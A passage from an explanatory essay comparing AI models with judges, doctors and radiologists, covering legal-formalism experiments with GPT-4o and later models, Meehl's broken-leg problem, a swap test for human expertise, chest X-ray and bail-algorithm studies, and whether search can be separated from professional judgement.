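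Spamann and Klöhn later gave the same case to 91 law students. Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o each of the case's four versions 25 times, summarising the longest documents because the full text was too long for the model. The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction, calculated from the differences between groups that Posner and Saran report.

| Precedent and defendant | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
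|---|---|---|---|
| Supports conviction, sympathetic | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Supports conviction, unsympathetic | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Supports reversal, sympathetic | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Supports reversal, unsympathetic | 88% | 61% | 72% |

Precedent clearly affected GPT-4o and the students, while sympathy had no significant effect on either. The judges showed the opposite pattern. They upheld the conviction more often when precedent pointed to reversal, though this may be chance, since there were only about eight judges per version.

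A formalist judge decides strictly by legal rules. Legal realists hold that judges also respond to morality, policy and their own preferences. Posner and Saran had little success making GPT-4o less formalist. When they told it to consider sympathy, it often acknowledged the defendant's later good conduct but then dismissed it. They also told it to decide as a legal realist in the version of the case where precedent favoured conviction and sympathy favoured reversal. It still upheld the conviction every time, adding policy reasons for following the precedent.

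Newer models mostly behaved in the same way. Posner and Saran repeated the experiment 14 times with different models and settings, and 12 of the results were closer to the students' than to the judges'. Gemini 3 Pro followed precedent and was not affected by sympathy. Llama 4 Scout responded to both, but more strongly to precedent.

*Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) uses a more ordinary dispute for its second comparison. Daniel Klerman and Spamann had asked 61 federal judges whether Kansas or Nebraska law governed the damages for a car accident. In the experiment, Kansas capped damages for pain and suffering at $250,000. Nebraska had no cap, so the injured passenger would receive $750,000 under its law.

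Some judges had to apply a Wyoming rule, which uses the law of the place where the accident happened. Others had to apply a South Dakota standard, which uses the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. Klerman and Spamann took this to mean the state where both parties lived at the time of the accident. They also varied where the accident happened and which party was more sympathetic.

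The judges followed the law, as the experimenters defined it, in 52% of cases. GPT-5 did so in all 200 of its runs, and Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 92%, GPT-4o 90%, o4-mini 79%, Llama 4 Maverick 75%, and Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 both 50%. Sympathy had no significant effect on any of the models. It had no significant effect on the judges this time either, so the war crimes experiment is weak evidence that sympathy generally influences judges.

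### Discretion or error

These results could mean that models lack the discretion that good judges use, or that judges often fail to apply the law. Posner and Saran take the first possibility seriously. The judges in the accident case seemed reluctant to limit the passenger's compensation. They applied the Kansas cap in 31% of cases, but the law called for it in 46%. Two judges under the Wyoming rule openly relied on a public policy exception to avoid it. Someone may need to depart from a rule when it produces an unjust result.

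Posner and Saran also point out that GPT-4o resembled the students. They argue that if following precedent more closely made GPT-4o a better judge than the professionals, the students would be better judges too, which is hard to believe. But the students could be better at one narrow exercise, such as applying an unfamiliar precedent within an hour, without being better judges overall.

The judges' written explanations suggest that many of them made mistakes. Under the South Dakota standard, 26 judges chose what the experimenters considered the wrong state. Fourteen of them had misapplied the test by considering where the parties lived after the accident instead of where they lived when it happened. In the war crimes case, three judges gave reasons that supported the opposite decision.

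Some of the other supposed errors may have been legitimate judgements. South Dakota's standard lists several factors, including the place of injury, and Posner and Saran doubt that the parties' shared home state must always prevail. One judge chose Kansas because the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment all took place there. That is a recognisable legal argument, although the judge also got a fact about the defendant's past wrong. Judges followed the law in 10 of 13 cases under Wyoming's plainer rule, compared with 22 of 48 under South Dakota's standard. The Wyoming group is small, but this difference would be expected if some of the apparent errors came from the looseness of South Dakota's standard.

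Real bail decisions raise the same problem. Posner and Saran discuss a 2018 study by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, who found that software predicting flight risk could have reduced jailing by 41.9% without increasing crime. New York law required judges to consider only flight risk, but many also considered public safety and the seriousness of the charge. A formalist would say that these judges disobeyed the statute, while a realist might say that they were correcting its omission of something important.

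On balance, the accident experiment shows more error than wise discretion among the judges. They had 50 minutes, with no clerks or colleagues to consult, so they would probably do better in court. The models' perfect scores are stronger evidence of accuracy than of judgement. Neither experiment included a case in which everyone would agree that following the rule was wrong, so neither could show whether a model would recognise such a case.

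Hidden discretion also makes decisions harder to appeal, because a party can't easily challenge a reason that nobody has stated. None of the judges in the war crimes case, for example, mentioned sympathy in their reasons.

A model's rulings may also depend on how good the lawyers are. In both experiments, the researchers wrote the arguments for each side, whereas real litigants are often unequally represented. Researchers at Maynooth University and University College Dublin found that the quality of legal arguments could sway every major model they tested, according to Scottish Legal News' *Study*. Good arguments should persuade a judge, but not so much that the better-funded side wins a weak case.

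### What would count as a correct answer

The accident experiment had an answer key, but hard cases usually don't. On Hart's view, a doubtful case has no correct answer until a court chooses one, so a model can at most predict the court's choice. On Dworkin's view, there is a correct answer, but finding it takes contestable reasoning on which judges themselves disagree.

Many researchers therefore measure agreement with experts. *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds* (Toohey, 2026) reports a study in which 16 law professors answered 40 questions about contract law and then graded answers without knowing who or what had written them. They preferred the AI's answer to a colleague's in 75% of nearly 3,000 comparisons. This is strong evidence that the models can write good answers to students' questions, but weaker evidence of judgement in hard cases, because experts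 who share a mistaken view will prefer answers that repeat it.

When a legal rule depends on what is reasonable, the views of ordinary people may matter more. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) put 25 questions to 500 people and 26 models. The questions included how many minutes a traffic stop should take and how much notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. About half the people gave a reasonable figure and the rest gave an ideal one. The models gave only reasonable figures, which often fell within the range of human answers.

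However, the models' answers varied less than people's, and models sometimes treated a flexible standard as a fixed rule. They also tended to favour governments and companies, and to agree more closely with people who were white, male, older and more educated. Patel and colleagues describe these findings as preliminary. If they hold up, high average agreement could hide the fact that a model's answers match the judgement of some groups more than others.

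Small changes in the wording of a question can also change a model's answer. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Not ready for the bench*, found that models' interpretations of legal texts were unstable and differed from people's. The leading models now do better than smaller ones on this, according to *Speaking of Language* (2026), but they still sometimes give implausible answers.

McBride argues in *The impact of data-driven legal technologies* that even an accurate answer isn't evidence of legal reasoning, because a model doesn't weigh the facts or reflect on what justice requires. This seems too strong, since people also judge one another's reasoning largely by what they say and write, and the models in the rule-breaking experiment responded to both wording and purpose in stories they had not seen before. But McBride is right that a correct answer can come from a process that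 would fail in a slightly different case.

GPT-4.1 did this in the accident experiment. It always chose the law of the parties' home state, which was the accepted answer every time under the South Dakota standard and never under the Wyoming rule. A test using only South Dakota cases would have shown perfect agreement with the experts.

A better test of judgement is to change a legally relevant detail of a case and see whether the model's answer changes, then change an irrelevant detail and see whether the answer stays the same. This can reveal a model that is repeating a common answer, even when nobody knows the correct answer to the hardest version of the case. But researchers can vary only the considerations they have thought of, and a hard case may depend on one they haven't.

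## Knowing what the system was not told

A decision can also depend on a fact that nobody gave the system. The American psychologist Paul Meehl illustrated this in the 1950s with a formula for predicting whether a man will go to the cinema tonight. The formula uses facts such as his age and occupation, and gives a probability of 90%. An observer who knows that the man has just broken his leg should ignore the formula.

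The formula leaves out broken legs because they are rare. If nobody in the original data had one, the data could not show how a broken leg affects a trip to the cinema.

Meehl generally favoured formulas over experts. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes a 1996 preface in which Meehl described a review of 136 studies. Clinicians predicted more accurately than statistical methods in at most 5% of them. A broken leg is a good reason to depart from a formula because anyone can check it and its effect is hardly in doubt. A judge may be just as confident in a feeling that a defendant seems unreliable, but others can't check that feeling and its bearing on the outcome is much less certain.

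### A test for added information

The broken leg is an example of contextual information. When a professional departs from a formula, it is hard for others to tell whether they know something extra or are only guessing. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) explains that comparing the professional's accuracy with the formula's doesn't settle the question.

Suppose an outcome is the sum of a fact X that everyone can see, a fact U that only the expert can see, and chance. Software uses X exactly. The expert notices only whether X and U are high or low, and is sometimes careless. The software can easily be more accurate overall, but no program limited to X could learn what the expert gets from U.

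A better test is whether the person's assessment helps predict the outcome after allowing for all the machine's inputs. If it doesn't, the person's assessments are unrelated to the outcome among cases with identical inputs. Statisticians write this as Y ⊥ Ŷ | X, where Y is the outcome, Ŷ is the person's assessment and X is the machine's inputs.

Alur and colleagues check this by swapping decisions between similar patients:

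1. Find pairs of patients whose inputs are identical, or as close as possible.
2. For each pair, toss a coin. On heads, swap the doctor's two decisions, so that each patient gets the decision meant for the other. On tails, leave them alone.
3. Count how many decisions in the shuffled data turn out to be wrong.
4. Repeat the shuffling many times, and compare the number of errors each time with the number in the real data.

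If the doctors know nothing beyond the inputs, their real decisions should be no better than the shuffled ones, because they have no reason to treat two patients with identical inputs differently. If the real decisions have fewer errors than almost every shuffled version, the doctors must have been using information beyond the inputs.

The researchers applied the test to 3,617 people who came to three US hospitals with bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors had to decide whom to admit. A standard tool, the Glasgow-Blatchford score, adds up points for facts such as blood pressure and haemoglobin, and according to guidelines, patients scoring 0 or 1 can safely go home. The researchers counted an admission as needed if the patient required urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and returned to hospital within 30 days. The table compares the doctors' decisions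 with simple rules based on the score.

| | Patients admitted | Correct decisions | Admitted, of those who needed it | Sent home, of those who didn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Admit if score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Admit if score is above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Admit if score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

A hospital looking only at this table might let the score decide, because it could then admit fewer patients and miss very few additional patients who needed a bed.

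The swap test gives a different result. A swap changes the number of errors only if one patient in the pair needed admission, the other didn't, and the doctors admitted just one of them. Of 1,000 pairs with identical inputs, 44 met these conditions. The doctors had admitted the right patient in 42 of them and the wrong one in 2, whereas guessing would have produced a roughly even split. None of the 1,000 shuffled versions did as well as the real decisions.

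The test does not show what the doctors knew. They may have asked about blood thinners, which make bleeding worse but are not part of the score and may not be in the patient's record. Or admission itself may have affected the outcome, since a patient already in a hospital bed may be more likely to have a procedure. Alur and colleagues reduce this problem by counting people who later returned, and a separate specialist usually decided on urgent treatment. But they acknowledge that the test doesn't account for decisions that change outcomes.

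A doctor who adds something in 42 pairs out of 1,000 adds little to the average decision, so it would help to know which cases benefit from the doctor's judgement. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) looks for groups of cases that an algorithm cannot tell apart and checks whether human opinions separate them. The study found that algorithms often beat people on average, but that human judgement could improve predictions in particular cases that could be identified in advance.

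### Chest X-rays with and without the patient's history

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) measured the value of contextual information directly, by supplying it for some readings and withholding it for others. They recruited 227 radiologists, most from companies that read scans remotely for US hospitals, to assess chest X-rays of former patients. The radiologists were given either the X-ray alone or the X-ray with an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both.

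The AI was CheXpert, an academic program trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It gave a probability for each condition from the image alone, without the clinical history, which consisted of the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. A cloudy area on a lung, for example, could be fluid, pus or blood. A persistent cough makes pus from pneumonia more likely, while the absence of a cough makes blood, and with it cancer, more likely.

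Most of these conditions have no conclusive test, and doctors order follow-up tests mainly for patients whose X-rays already worry them. The researchers therefore used the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, who had both the X-ray and the history, as the diagnostic standard. A condition counted as present if the average of the probabilities they gave was above 50%. Accuracy here means agreement with this panel. A patient would probably benefit from a reading closer to the panel's, although all five radiologists could be wrong about the same case.

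The main results cover two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and central chest. The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but its predictions made no significant difference to their average accuracy. The clinical history did improve their accuracy, bringing their probabilities 4.0% closer to the diagnostic standard, a small gain of roughly one percentage point on a typical error of 22 points.

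When the radiologists could see the AI's predictions, the average distance between its probabilities and theirs fell by 18.3%. This helped when the AI gave a condition a very low probability and did harm when its prediction was uncertain, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. The predictions also tended to help undecided radiologists and to mislead those who had been confident, usually correctly, that a condition was absent.

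Someone who reasons perfectly cannot expect to do worse with more information, because they can always ignore it. The radiologists must therefore have been combining the AI's predictions with their own views incorrectly.

### Counting the same evidence twice

One of the two errors Agarwal and colleagues identify is automation neglect, which means giving a machine's output less weight than its accuracy warrants. In their best-fitting model, radiologists gave their own opinion a weight of 0.88 and the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26, where 1 would mean taking the evidence at face value.

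The harm comes from treating the AI's opinion as independent evidence when much of it is based on the same X-ray the radiologist reads. The other error, automation neglect, would not make decisions worse alone, because radiologists who gave the AI too little weight would still adjust their judgement in the right direction, but not far enough.

Suppose a radiologist is assessing a patient from a group in which 20% have pneumonia, so the odds are 1 to 4. The radiologist sees a cloudy patch that is six times as common in people with pneumonia as in people without it. Under Bayes' rule, this multiplies the odds by six, giving 6 to 4, or a probability of 60%.

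The AI analyses the same image, detects the same patch and also reports 60%. If it detected nothing else, its report adds no new information and the right answer is still 60%. A radiologist who treats the report as independent evidence will multiply the odds by six again, giving 36 to 4, or 90%.

The two errors can occur together and partly offset each other. With the weights the researchers estimated, the radiologist in this example would go from 60% to about 69%. This increase would be too small if the AI had found something new, but it is too large when the AI has only found the same patch.

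Double counting can even push an estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose the AI reports 30% instead. The radiologist has already counted the patch and reached 60%, so a figure of only 30% from a fairly reliable program that analysed the same patch may be a reason to lower the estimate. But a radiologist who compares the 30% with the starting figure of 20% may take it as further evidence of pneumonia and raise the estimate. Something like this happened in the experiment when the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%. Radiologists who saw it gave higher estimates on average than those who didn't, while correct reasoning would have lowered their estimates.

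This account of the errors is less certain than the basic results, because the researchers had not registered the model in advance and it assumes that the probabilities radiologists gave without AI capture whatever they and the AI had both taken from the image. But it fits the data better than the obvious alternatives. For example, radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, whereas fear of being sued might have led them only to raise estimates.

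### Giving each case to a person or to the AI

If radiologists are bad at combining the AI's prediction with their own judgement, it may be better to rely on only one of the two. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best way to use the AI's probability to assign each X-ray to the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction.

When the AI is confident that a condition is absent, it does better alone than a radiologist who sees its prediction, and no radiologist has to be paid to read the image. When the AI is unsure, a radiologist does better than the AI, and does best without seeing its prediction. A radiologist with AI is therefore the best choice in few cases. Seeing the predictions also made radiologists about 4% slower.

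How cases should be divided between AI and people depends on how bad each kind of error is. The radiologists' own recommendations implied that a false alarm was typically half as bad as a missed condition, which means acting once the probability of the condition exceeds about 33%. The researchers then varied the dollar cost of a miss. For cloudy areas in the lungs, the AI should decide almost every case if a miss costs less than $100. If a miss costs enough, people should take part in 51% of cases, mostly without AI.

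This arrangement has a drawback that average results don't show. In Meehl's example the formula was 90% confident, so if confident predictions were accepted without review, nobody would consult the person who knew about the leg. Similarly, under the radiology calculation, nobody would read the clinical history in the cases that the AI handles alone. That may well be worth it overall, but the errors would fall on patients whose histories contained the decisive fact.

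If radiologists learned to combine the AI's opinion with their own correctly, many more cases should go to a radiologist with AI. Alternatively, radiologists could record their own estimates first and let a formula combine them with the AI's. The researchers measured accuracy as the chance that a patient with the condition gets a higher probability than a patient without it. On this measure the AI scored 0.85 and a statistical combination of the two opinions scored 0.88, which would beat 86% of the radiologists. However, radiologists who knew about the formula might exaggerate their estimates to get the result they wanted.

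The case for having people and AI work separately also depends on the task. In the Swedish breast screening trial, radiologists who saw the software's risk score found more cancers than those working without it. The trial also changed how many people read each image, so it cannot isolate the effect of seeing the score. But it is a reason not to assume the chest X-ray result holds for every kind of assistance.

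Individual radiologists differed widely, and 48% of them did better with AI. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) reanalysed the data for all 227 radiologists to find out who benefits, using 15 findings instead of two. Average accuracy was 90.09% without AI and 90.61% with it. Radiologists who were less accurate on their own tended to gain more. So did those who were better calibrated, meaning that their average confidence was closer to how often they were right.

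Both relationships are modest. Among radiologists with similar calibration, a fairly typical difference in unaided accuracy (one standard deviation) went with a difference of about 0.7 percentage points in the gain from AI. Among radiologists with similar accuracy, a difference of one standard deviation in calibration went with a difference of about 0.5 points. The calibration result was not statistically significant under two other measures of calibration, so a hospital should not use it to choose which radiologists get the software, although it makes sense that people who know how often they are wrong would be better at deciding when to rely on something else.

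### Judges who override a bail algorithm

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 62 bail judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States, who decided whether to release defendants before trial. The law let them consider only the risk that a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested for a new crime. An algorithm scored each defendant and recommended release or detention. In 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020, the judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

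It is hard to tell whether the overrides were right, because nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Judges also differ in leniency, and a judge who releases more people may see more misconduct without being any worse at predicting it. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they compared that group with the 80% whom the algorithm rated safest.

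The court assigned cases almost at random among the judges on duty, so different judges dealt with similar groups of defendants. The researchers used this to estimate what the jailed defendants would have done. Some judges released nearly everyone in the lower-risk groups, so the outcomes of their cases indicate how those defendants behave when free. The researchers extended the pattern across judges to estimate the rest.

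They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, misconduct among released defendants was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been if the algorithm had chosen the same number of people to release. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than if they had chosen at random, with a wide margin of error. Overall, 15.9% of released defendants missed court or were arrested again, compared with an estimated 14.7% if the court had released everybody. Releasing everybody would still have led to more incidents in total, but the difference in rates means that the judges' choice of whom to detain was, on the whole, worse than a random one.

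The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues report the same split in the version that *The Review of Economic Studies* published in 2025.

The better and weaker judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants who looked similar on paper. To find out how the groups differed, the researchers built a new algorithm that predicted the judges' decisions from the original algorithm's inputs. The better judges outperformed this imitation, which suggests that they were also making good use of other facts. The weaker judges did worse than their imitation, so whatever else they considered was making their decisions less accurate.

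The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address and too little to warnings from court staff. After another defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they also became more likely to jail people the algorithm rated low-risk. In a survey, they attached more importance to race than the better judges did, and less to mental health, drug use and money. Years of experience did not predict which group a judge was in. These explanations are tentative, partly because the data are too noisy to rank individual judges reliably.

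The results were similar when the researchers counted only violent crime or weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, and the judges who predicted misconduct better also tended to produce smaller racial disparities. This makes it less likely that the weaker judges were pursuing other aims, such as preventing violence or treating racial groups more equally. The law also gave these judges one main aim, so calling their overrides mistakes is more reasonable than it would be in sentencing, where several aims are legitimate.

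Access to extra facts was therefore not enough, because every judge had them and for most they did more harm than good. An out-of-state address can seem like a decisive reason to override the system's prediction to a judge who has never checked how often such defendants fail to appear.

### How long the advantage lasts

The software in these studies lacked much of the contextual information only because nobody had entered it. The bail judges generally decided before the hearing, from a written report, and the hearing usually took less than five minutes by video. The report described the charges in detail and mentioned things like homelessness and signs of mental illness. Even the judges who outperformed the algorithm were probably relying largely on text that a newer system could read.

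The same is true of the X-ray patients' histories, which were already in hospital computers. Agarwal and colleagues explain that building a large training set from them is difficult because US privacy rules require someone to check the text by hand. Either the rules or the cost of checking could change. Clinics can also record consultations, and cameras can capture how a patient walks into the room, giving the system some facts that only the doctor had before.

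Using rare facts is also becoming less of a human speciality. Meehl's formula could not have taken the broken leg into account, because it had no variable for it. A language model can infer that someone with a broken leg will probably not go to the cinema, without needing data on similar cases.

A hospital could rerun the swap test whenever it gives a system more information, to see whether the doctors still add anything. Pairing patients with identical inputs becomes harder as the inputs grow, because no two patients have the same full record. The hospital could instead pair patients the system rated at the same risk. The result would then apply only to that system, and a better one using the same records might leave the doctors with nothing to add.

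Physical examination is harder to replace. A doctor may feel a patient's abdominal muscles tighten when pressed, or smell alcohol on the patient's breath. The doctor can type these signs into the record for the system to use, but must first notice them and think them worth typing. Sensors will probably pick up some of them, though an emergency department is unlikely to install a sensor for everything a doctor might notice.

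Some facts stay out of the record because the person who reveals them wants them left out. Suppose a woman tells her doctor she has stopped taking her tablets because her husband controls the money. She asks the doctor not to write it down, because her husband reads her medical records online. A microphone in the room could capture this, but she might say nothing if she knew it was there. Recording more conversations can therefore lead people to disclose less. But some people may find it easier to admit something embarrassing to a program than to a doctor they will meet again.

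Lawyers hear things in confidence too, but judges can make less use of private knowledge, because a court should generally decide on material that both sides have had a chance to answer. The clerk who knows that the debtor's building burned down should raise it with the parties, and the information then goes into the file, where software can find it.

Other facts are not in any file because nobody has asked for them. The woman with the shadow on her lung might not mention that she had pneumonia in the spring unless her doctor asks whether she has been ill. A program can ask that too, and routine questions are easy to automate. But her doctor may think to ask only after seeing on the scan that something about the shadow looks more like a scar than a tumour.

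## Whether searching can be separated from judging

Searching is separable from judging when software can gather the material and a professional can then decide as well as if they had read all of it themselves. This is true of some decisions in law and medicine but not others, although plans for using AI in these fields usually rely on it. A doctor who asks about pneumonia because a shadow looks like a scar, for example, is searching and judging at the same time.

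### What separability requires

Let D be the full material, such as every page of the woman's medical record, and let M be what the software hands over, which could be a set of extracts, a summary or a probability. The doctor adds contextual information, c, and payoffs, u. With the full material, the best action is the one that maximises

Σ P(state | D, c) × u(action, state)

where the sum runs over the possible states, here cancer and no cancer. A doctor who has only the software's output maximises the same sum with M in place of D. Separability means that both calculations pick the same action, for every c and every u.

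Requiring this for every u is demanding. Suppose the doctor would estimate the woman's risk of cancer at 6% from the full record, but estimates it at 3% from the summary. If her threshold for a biopsy is 4%, she should have one but won't get it. Some threshold always lies between two different probabilities, so M must lead the doctor to exactly the same probability as D would. Statisticians call a summary with this property sufficient.

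The doctor's contextual information makes the condition even harder to meet. Suppose the record mentions that the woman spent a winter in Arizona. On its own, this barely affects her risk of cancer, so a summary could omit it and still lead to the right probability. But if she tells the doctor she had pneumonia in the spring, the trip matters, because a fungus in the desert soil there causes a lung infection that can leave a shadow resembling a tumour.

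Weaker versions of the definition are easier to satisfy. If every patient had a threshold of 10%, mistaking 6% for 3% would do no harm. Handing over the entire record always meets the full definition, but it saves nobody any reading. The practical question is how much the software can leave out, and for whom.

Anyone who hands over a search is relying on three premises:

1. Somebody can settle what is relevant before the judging starts.
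2. The software's output keeps everything that could change the decision.
3. The person deciding can tell when the output is deficient.

A perfect search would make the last of these unnecessary. Real searches miss things, and a person who notices can look further.

### Dividing professional work into tasks

Susskind and Susskind (2018) argue in *The Future of the Professions* that professionals wrongly treat their work as indivisible. Once someone lists the tasks that make up a job, many turn out to be routine enough for a machine or a less expert person. Richard Susskind had tried this in 1988, when he and the Oxford lawyer Phillip Capper released a program that let users find out, without consulting Capper, whether a British statute on hidden damage applied to them and when it was too late to sue.

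Susskind and Susskind think people go to professionals for judgement because they are uncertain, so the useful question is whether a machine could handle that uncertainty better. Professionals often object that a machine cannot exercise judgement, but the Susskinds think this addresses the wrong question. The machine does not have to copy the expert's thinking. Garry Kasparov could not have explained how he played chess, but in 1997 the computer Deep Blue beat him by examining up to 330 million moves a second.

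This is a good answer to professionals who conclude that no machine could match their skill because they can't explain it themselves. It is less helpful on whether searching can be separated from judging, which concerns what gets lost between one task and the next. Deep Blue searched the possible moves and also chose which one to play, rather than passing a shortlist to a grandmaster, so the example supports automating search and judgement together more than it supports dividing them.

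The law professor Frank Pasquale opposes separating searching from judging. His paper *Professional Judgment in an Era of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2019) is mainly about health care and education. He accepts that splitting jobs into tasks makes sense in much of industry, but says that professionals have to assess a case as a whole, combining facts with values. He also rejects the idea that gathering data is a routine first step, because choosing, cleaning and interpreting data well requires professional judgement.

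One of Pasquale's examples is a patient with a slight ache, who could learn to live with it, take a drug or have physiotherapy. Doctors, insurers and hospital managers may reasonably disagree about which factors are relevant to that choice. Official guidance doesn't always settle such disagreements. He counts at least five sets of guidelines for congestive heart failure alone.

In *Automating the Professions*, his review of the Susskinds' book for the Los Angeles Review of Books, Pasquale adds that defining the task is often part of the job. US health insurers, for instance, limit which doctors their customers can use. Before anyone can search for gaps in an insurer's list, someone has to decide whether 25 or 50 miles is too far to travel to a stomach specialist.

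Pasquale calls such assessments irreducibly holistic, but his examples show only that somebody must define relevance before the search. That person need not decide each case. A regulator could settle on 25 miles once, and software could then check every customer's address. This division of labour fails when the definition has to change during the work.

### Relevance and the theory of the case

Edward Levi, an American legal scholar, thought that the definition changes in this way whenever courts reason from earlier cases. In *An Introduction to Legal Reasoning* (1949), he describes three steps. A judge sees a similarity between an earlier case and the present one, states the rule of law inherent in the earlier case, and applies that rule to the present case. Finding the similarity is the key step. A search that needs the rule to identify similar cases therefore cannot begin, because the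 judge states the rule only after seeing the similarity.

A British case of 1932 shows the difficulty. A woman fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle with a decomposing snail in it, and the court held that the manufacturer could be liable although she had no contract with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* uses the case to ask what makes two cases the same in all relevant respects. The ginger beer could be classed as a drink, something people consume, an article for human use, or a product that can injure if made carelessly. In 1935 judges applied the decision to woollen underwear that had given a man dermatitis. A lawyer researching the underwear case would not have looked for the snail case if he thought of it as being about drinks.

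A modern language model might well make that connection, since it can match cases on more than shared words. But Levi also points out that a later judge may dismiss a fact that the earlier judge thought important, or stress one that the earlier judge thought irrelevant. A summary that faithfully reports the earlier judge's reasons can therefore leave out a fact that the later judge needs.

Deciding which facts to extract from the current file also takes judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a rule that a person who receives trust property as a gift must return it if the trustee had no right to give it away. A later court may make an exception for someone who had already used the gift as security for a loan, which lawyers call distinguishing the earlier case. Software that searches a file for the elements of the original rule could leave out the loan, because the loan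 becomes relevant only when someone proposes the exception.

In the debt case, a clerk might ask software for decisions about refunds, or might instead ask why a payment restarts the limitation period. One traditional answer is that a debtor who pays is acknowledging the debt. If the lender made a refund on its own initiative, the debtor has acknowledged nothing, so the useful precedents may concern payments made by mistake or by a stranger, and may not contain the word "refund".

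Courts have a partial remedy, because each side searches for its own theory. Levi thought a hearing is fair because competing analogies come before the court, not because the judge is perfectly impartial. But the man who owes $4,200 never answered the claim, so the argument that the refund was not a payment will come up only if the clerk thinks of it or the software generates it.

Doctors also change what they are looking for as they go. Suppose a woman complains of tiredness, and a blood test shows she is short of iron. Her doctor then asks about bleeding, learns that she takes ibuprofen every day for a bad knee, and begins to suspect a stomach ulcer. The ibuprofen was probably already in her record, but a search for causes of tiredness could easily have ranked it below her sleep and her thyroid results.

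Even with a fixed hypothesis, relevance can depend on payoffs. Of the two patients with an 8% risk of cancer, one has a biopsy threshold of 5% and the other 10%. Suppose a blood test would change the risk to either 6% or 11%. The first patient should have a biopsy whatever the result, so the test cannot affect her decision. The second should have one only if her risk rises to 11%. Software without the patients' thresholds can't identify which of them needs the test.

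Relevance is still predictable in most cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most court cases create no precedent, because the parties agree on the law and dispute only what happened. Software can also search under several theories at once and return the results for each, though this covers only the theories somebody has thought of and leaves more to read.

### What a label leaves out

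Software often returns a category instead of documents, and using a category means deciding how much certainty is enough. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, the philosopher Richard Rudner (1953) argued that scientists make the same decision, because evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis and a scientist who accepts one must judge the evidence strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Accepting that a drug is free of poison takes stronger evidence than accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

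Richard Jeffrey argued in 1956 that scientists should report how probable hypotheses are, rather than accept or reject them, and leave other people to act on those probabilities. For example, a batch of vaccine might go to children or to laboratory animals, and no single decision to call it safe would suit both uses.

An example with invented numbers shows how Jeffrey's advice can help. Suppose software labels a scan "negative" whenever the risk of cancer is below 5%. Of 1,000 patients with that label, 900 have a risk of 0.1% and 100 have a risk of 4%. All of them have a decision threshold of 2%, meaning they regard a missed cancer as 49 times as bad as a needless biopsy.

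The average risk among the 1,000 patients is about 0.5%, so a doctor who sees only the label will recommend no biopsies. A doctor who sees the probabilities will recommend a biopsy for each of the 100 patients at 4%, which will find about four cancers and result in 96 needless biopsies. By the patients' standard, missing four cancers is as bad as 196 needless biopsies, so they are worse off if the doctor sees only the label. Patients with a threshold of 10% would be no worse off, because both 0.1% and 4% are well below it.

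Reporting a calibrated probability fixes this, since about 4% of the patients given a figure of 4% will turn out to have cancer. But this works only for the question the software was built to answer. The probability of cancer does not show whether a tumour is growing quickly, or whether the shadow is an infection that needs drugs.

Software can also be well calibrated without using all the material. A program that gave every patient the clinic's average risk would be perfectly calibrated but of little use. A single number doesn't show whether the software has already accounted for the shadow's scar-like shape. A doctor who adjusts the number for that shape may therefore count the same evidence twice, as radiologists did in the chest X-ray experiment.

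Rudner had anticipated Jeffrey's reply, and said that settling on a probability is itself accepting a hypothesis. In 2000 the philosopher Heather Douglas gave a fuller answer, arguing that scientists have to weigh the consequences of error long before they reach a conclusion, when they choose methods and describe their data. In studies of whether dioxins cause cancer, pathologists who examined the same slides of rat liver disagreed about which showed tumours. Counting borderline slides as tumours makes a false alarm about dioxins more likely, and leaving them out makes a missed danger more likely. Magnus summarises the position in *Science, Values, and the Priority of Evidence* as the view that the weighing occurs in the formulation of the evidence itself.

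Developers of medical AI make similar choices. Someone has to label the borderline scans in the training data, and the model's probabilities depend on those labels. But Henschen argues in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?* that Douglas fails to refute Jeffrey's objection. A pathologist could, after all, report a 60% chance that a slide shows a tumour, and a statistician could carry that uncertainty through to the final figure.

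In principle this answers Douglas, but few laboratories record every doubt, and someone eventually has to decide what to write down. How much harm this does depends on the decision the patient faces. If a convention about borderline scans changes an estimated risk from 1.5% to 2.5%, it changes the decision for a patient with a threshold of 2% but not for one with a threshold of 10%.

### Knowing what the search missed

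A person can make up for an incomplete search only if they realise it is incomplete. In 1985 David Blair and M. E. Maron published a test of whether lawyers notice. The lawyers were defending a company in a large lawsuit and had about 40,000 documents (some 350,000 pages) in a full-text search system. They said they needed to find at least 75% of the documents relevant to each request. Trained assistants ran the searches and brought back the results, and the lawyers asked for more until they were satisfied.

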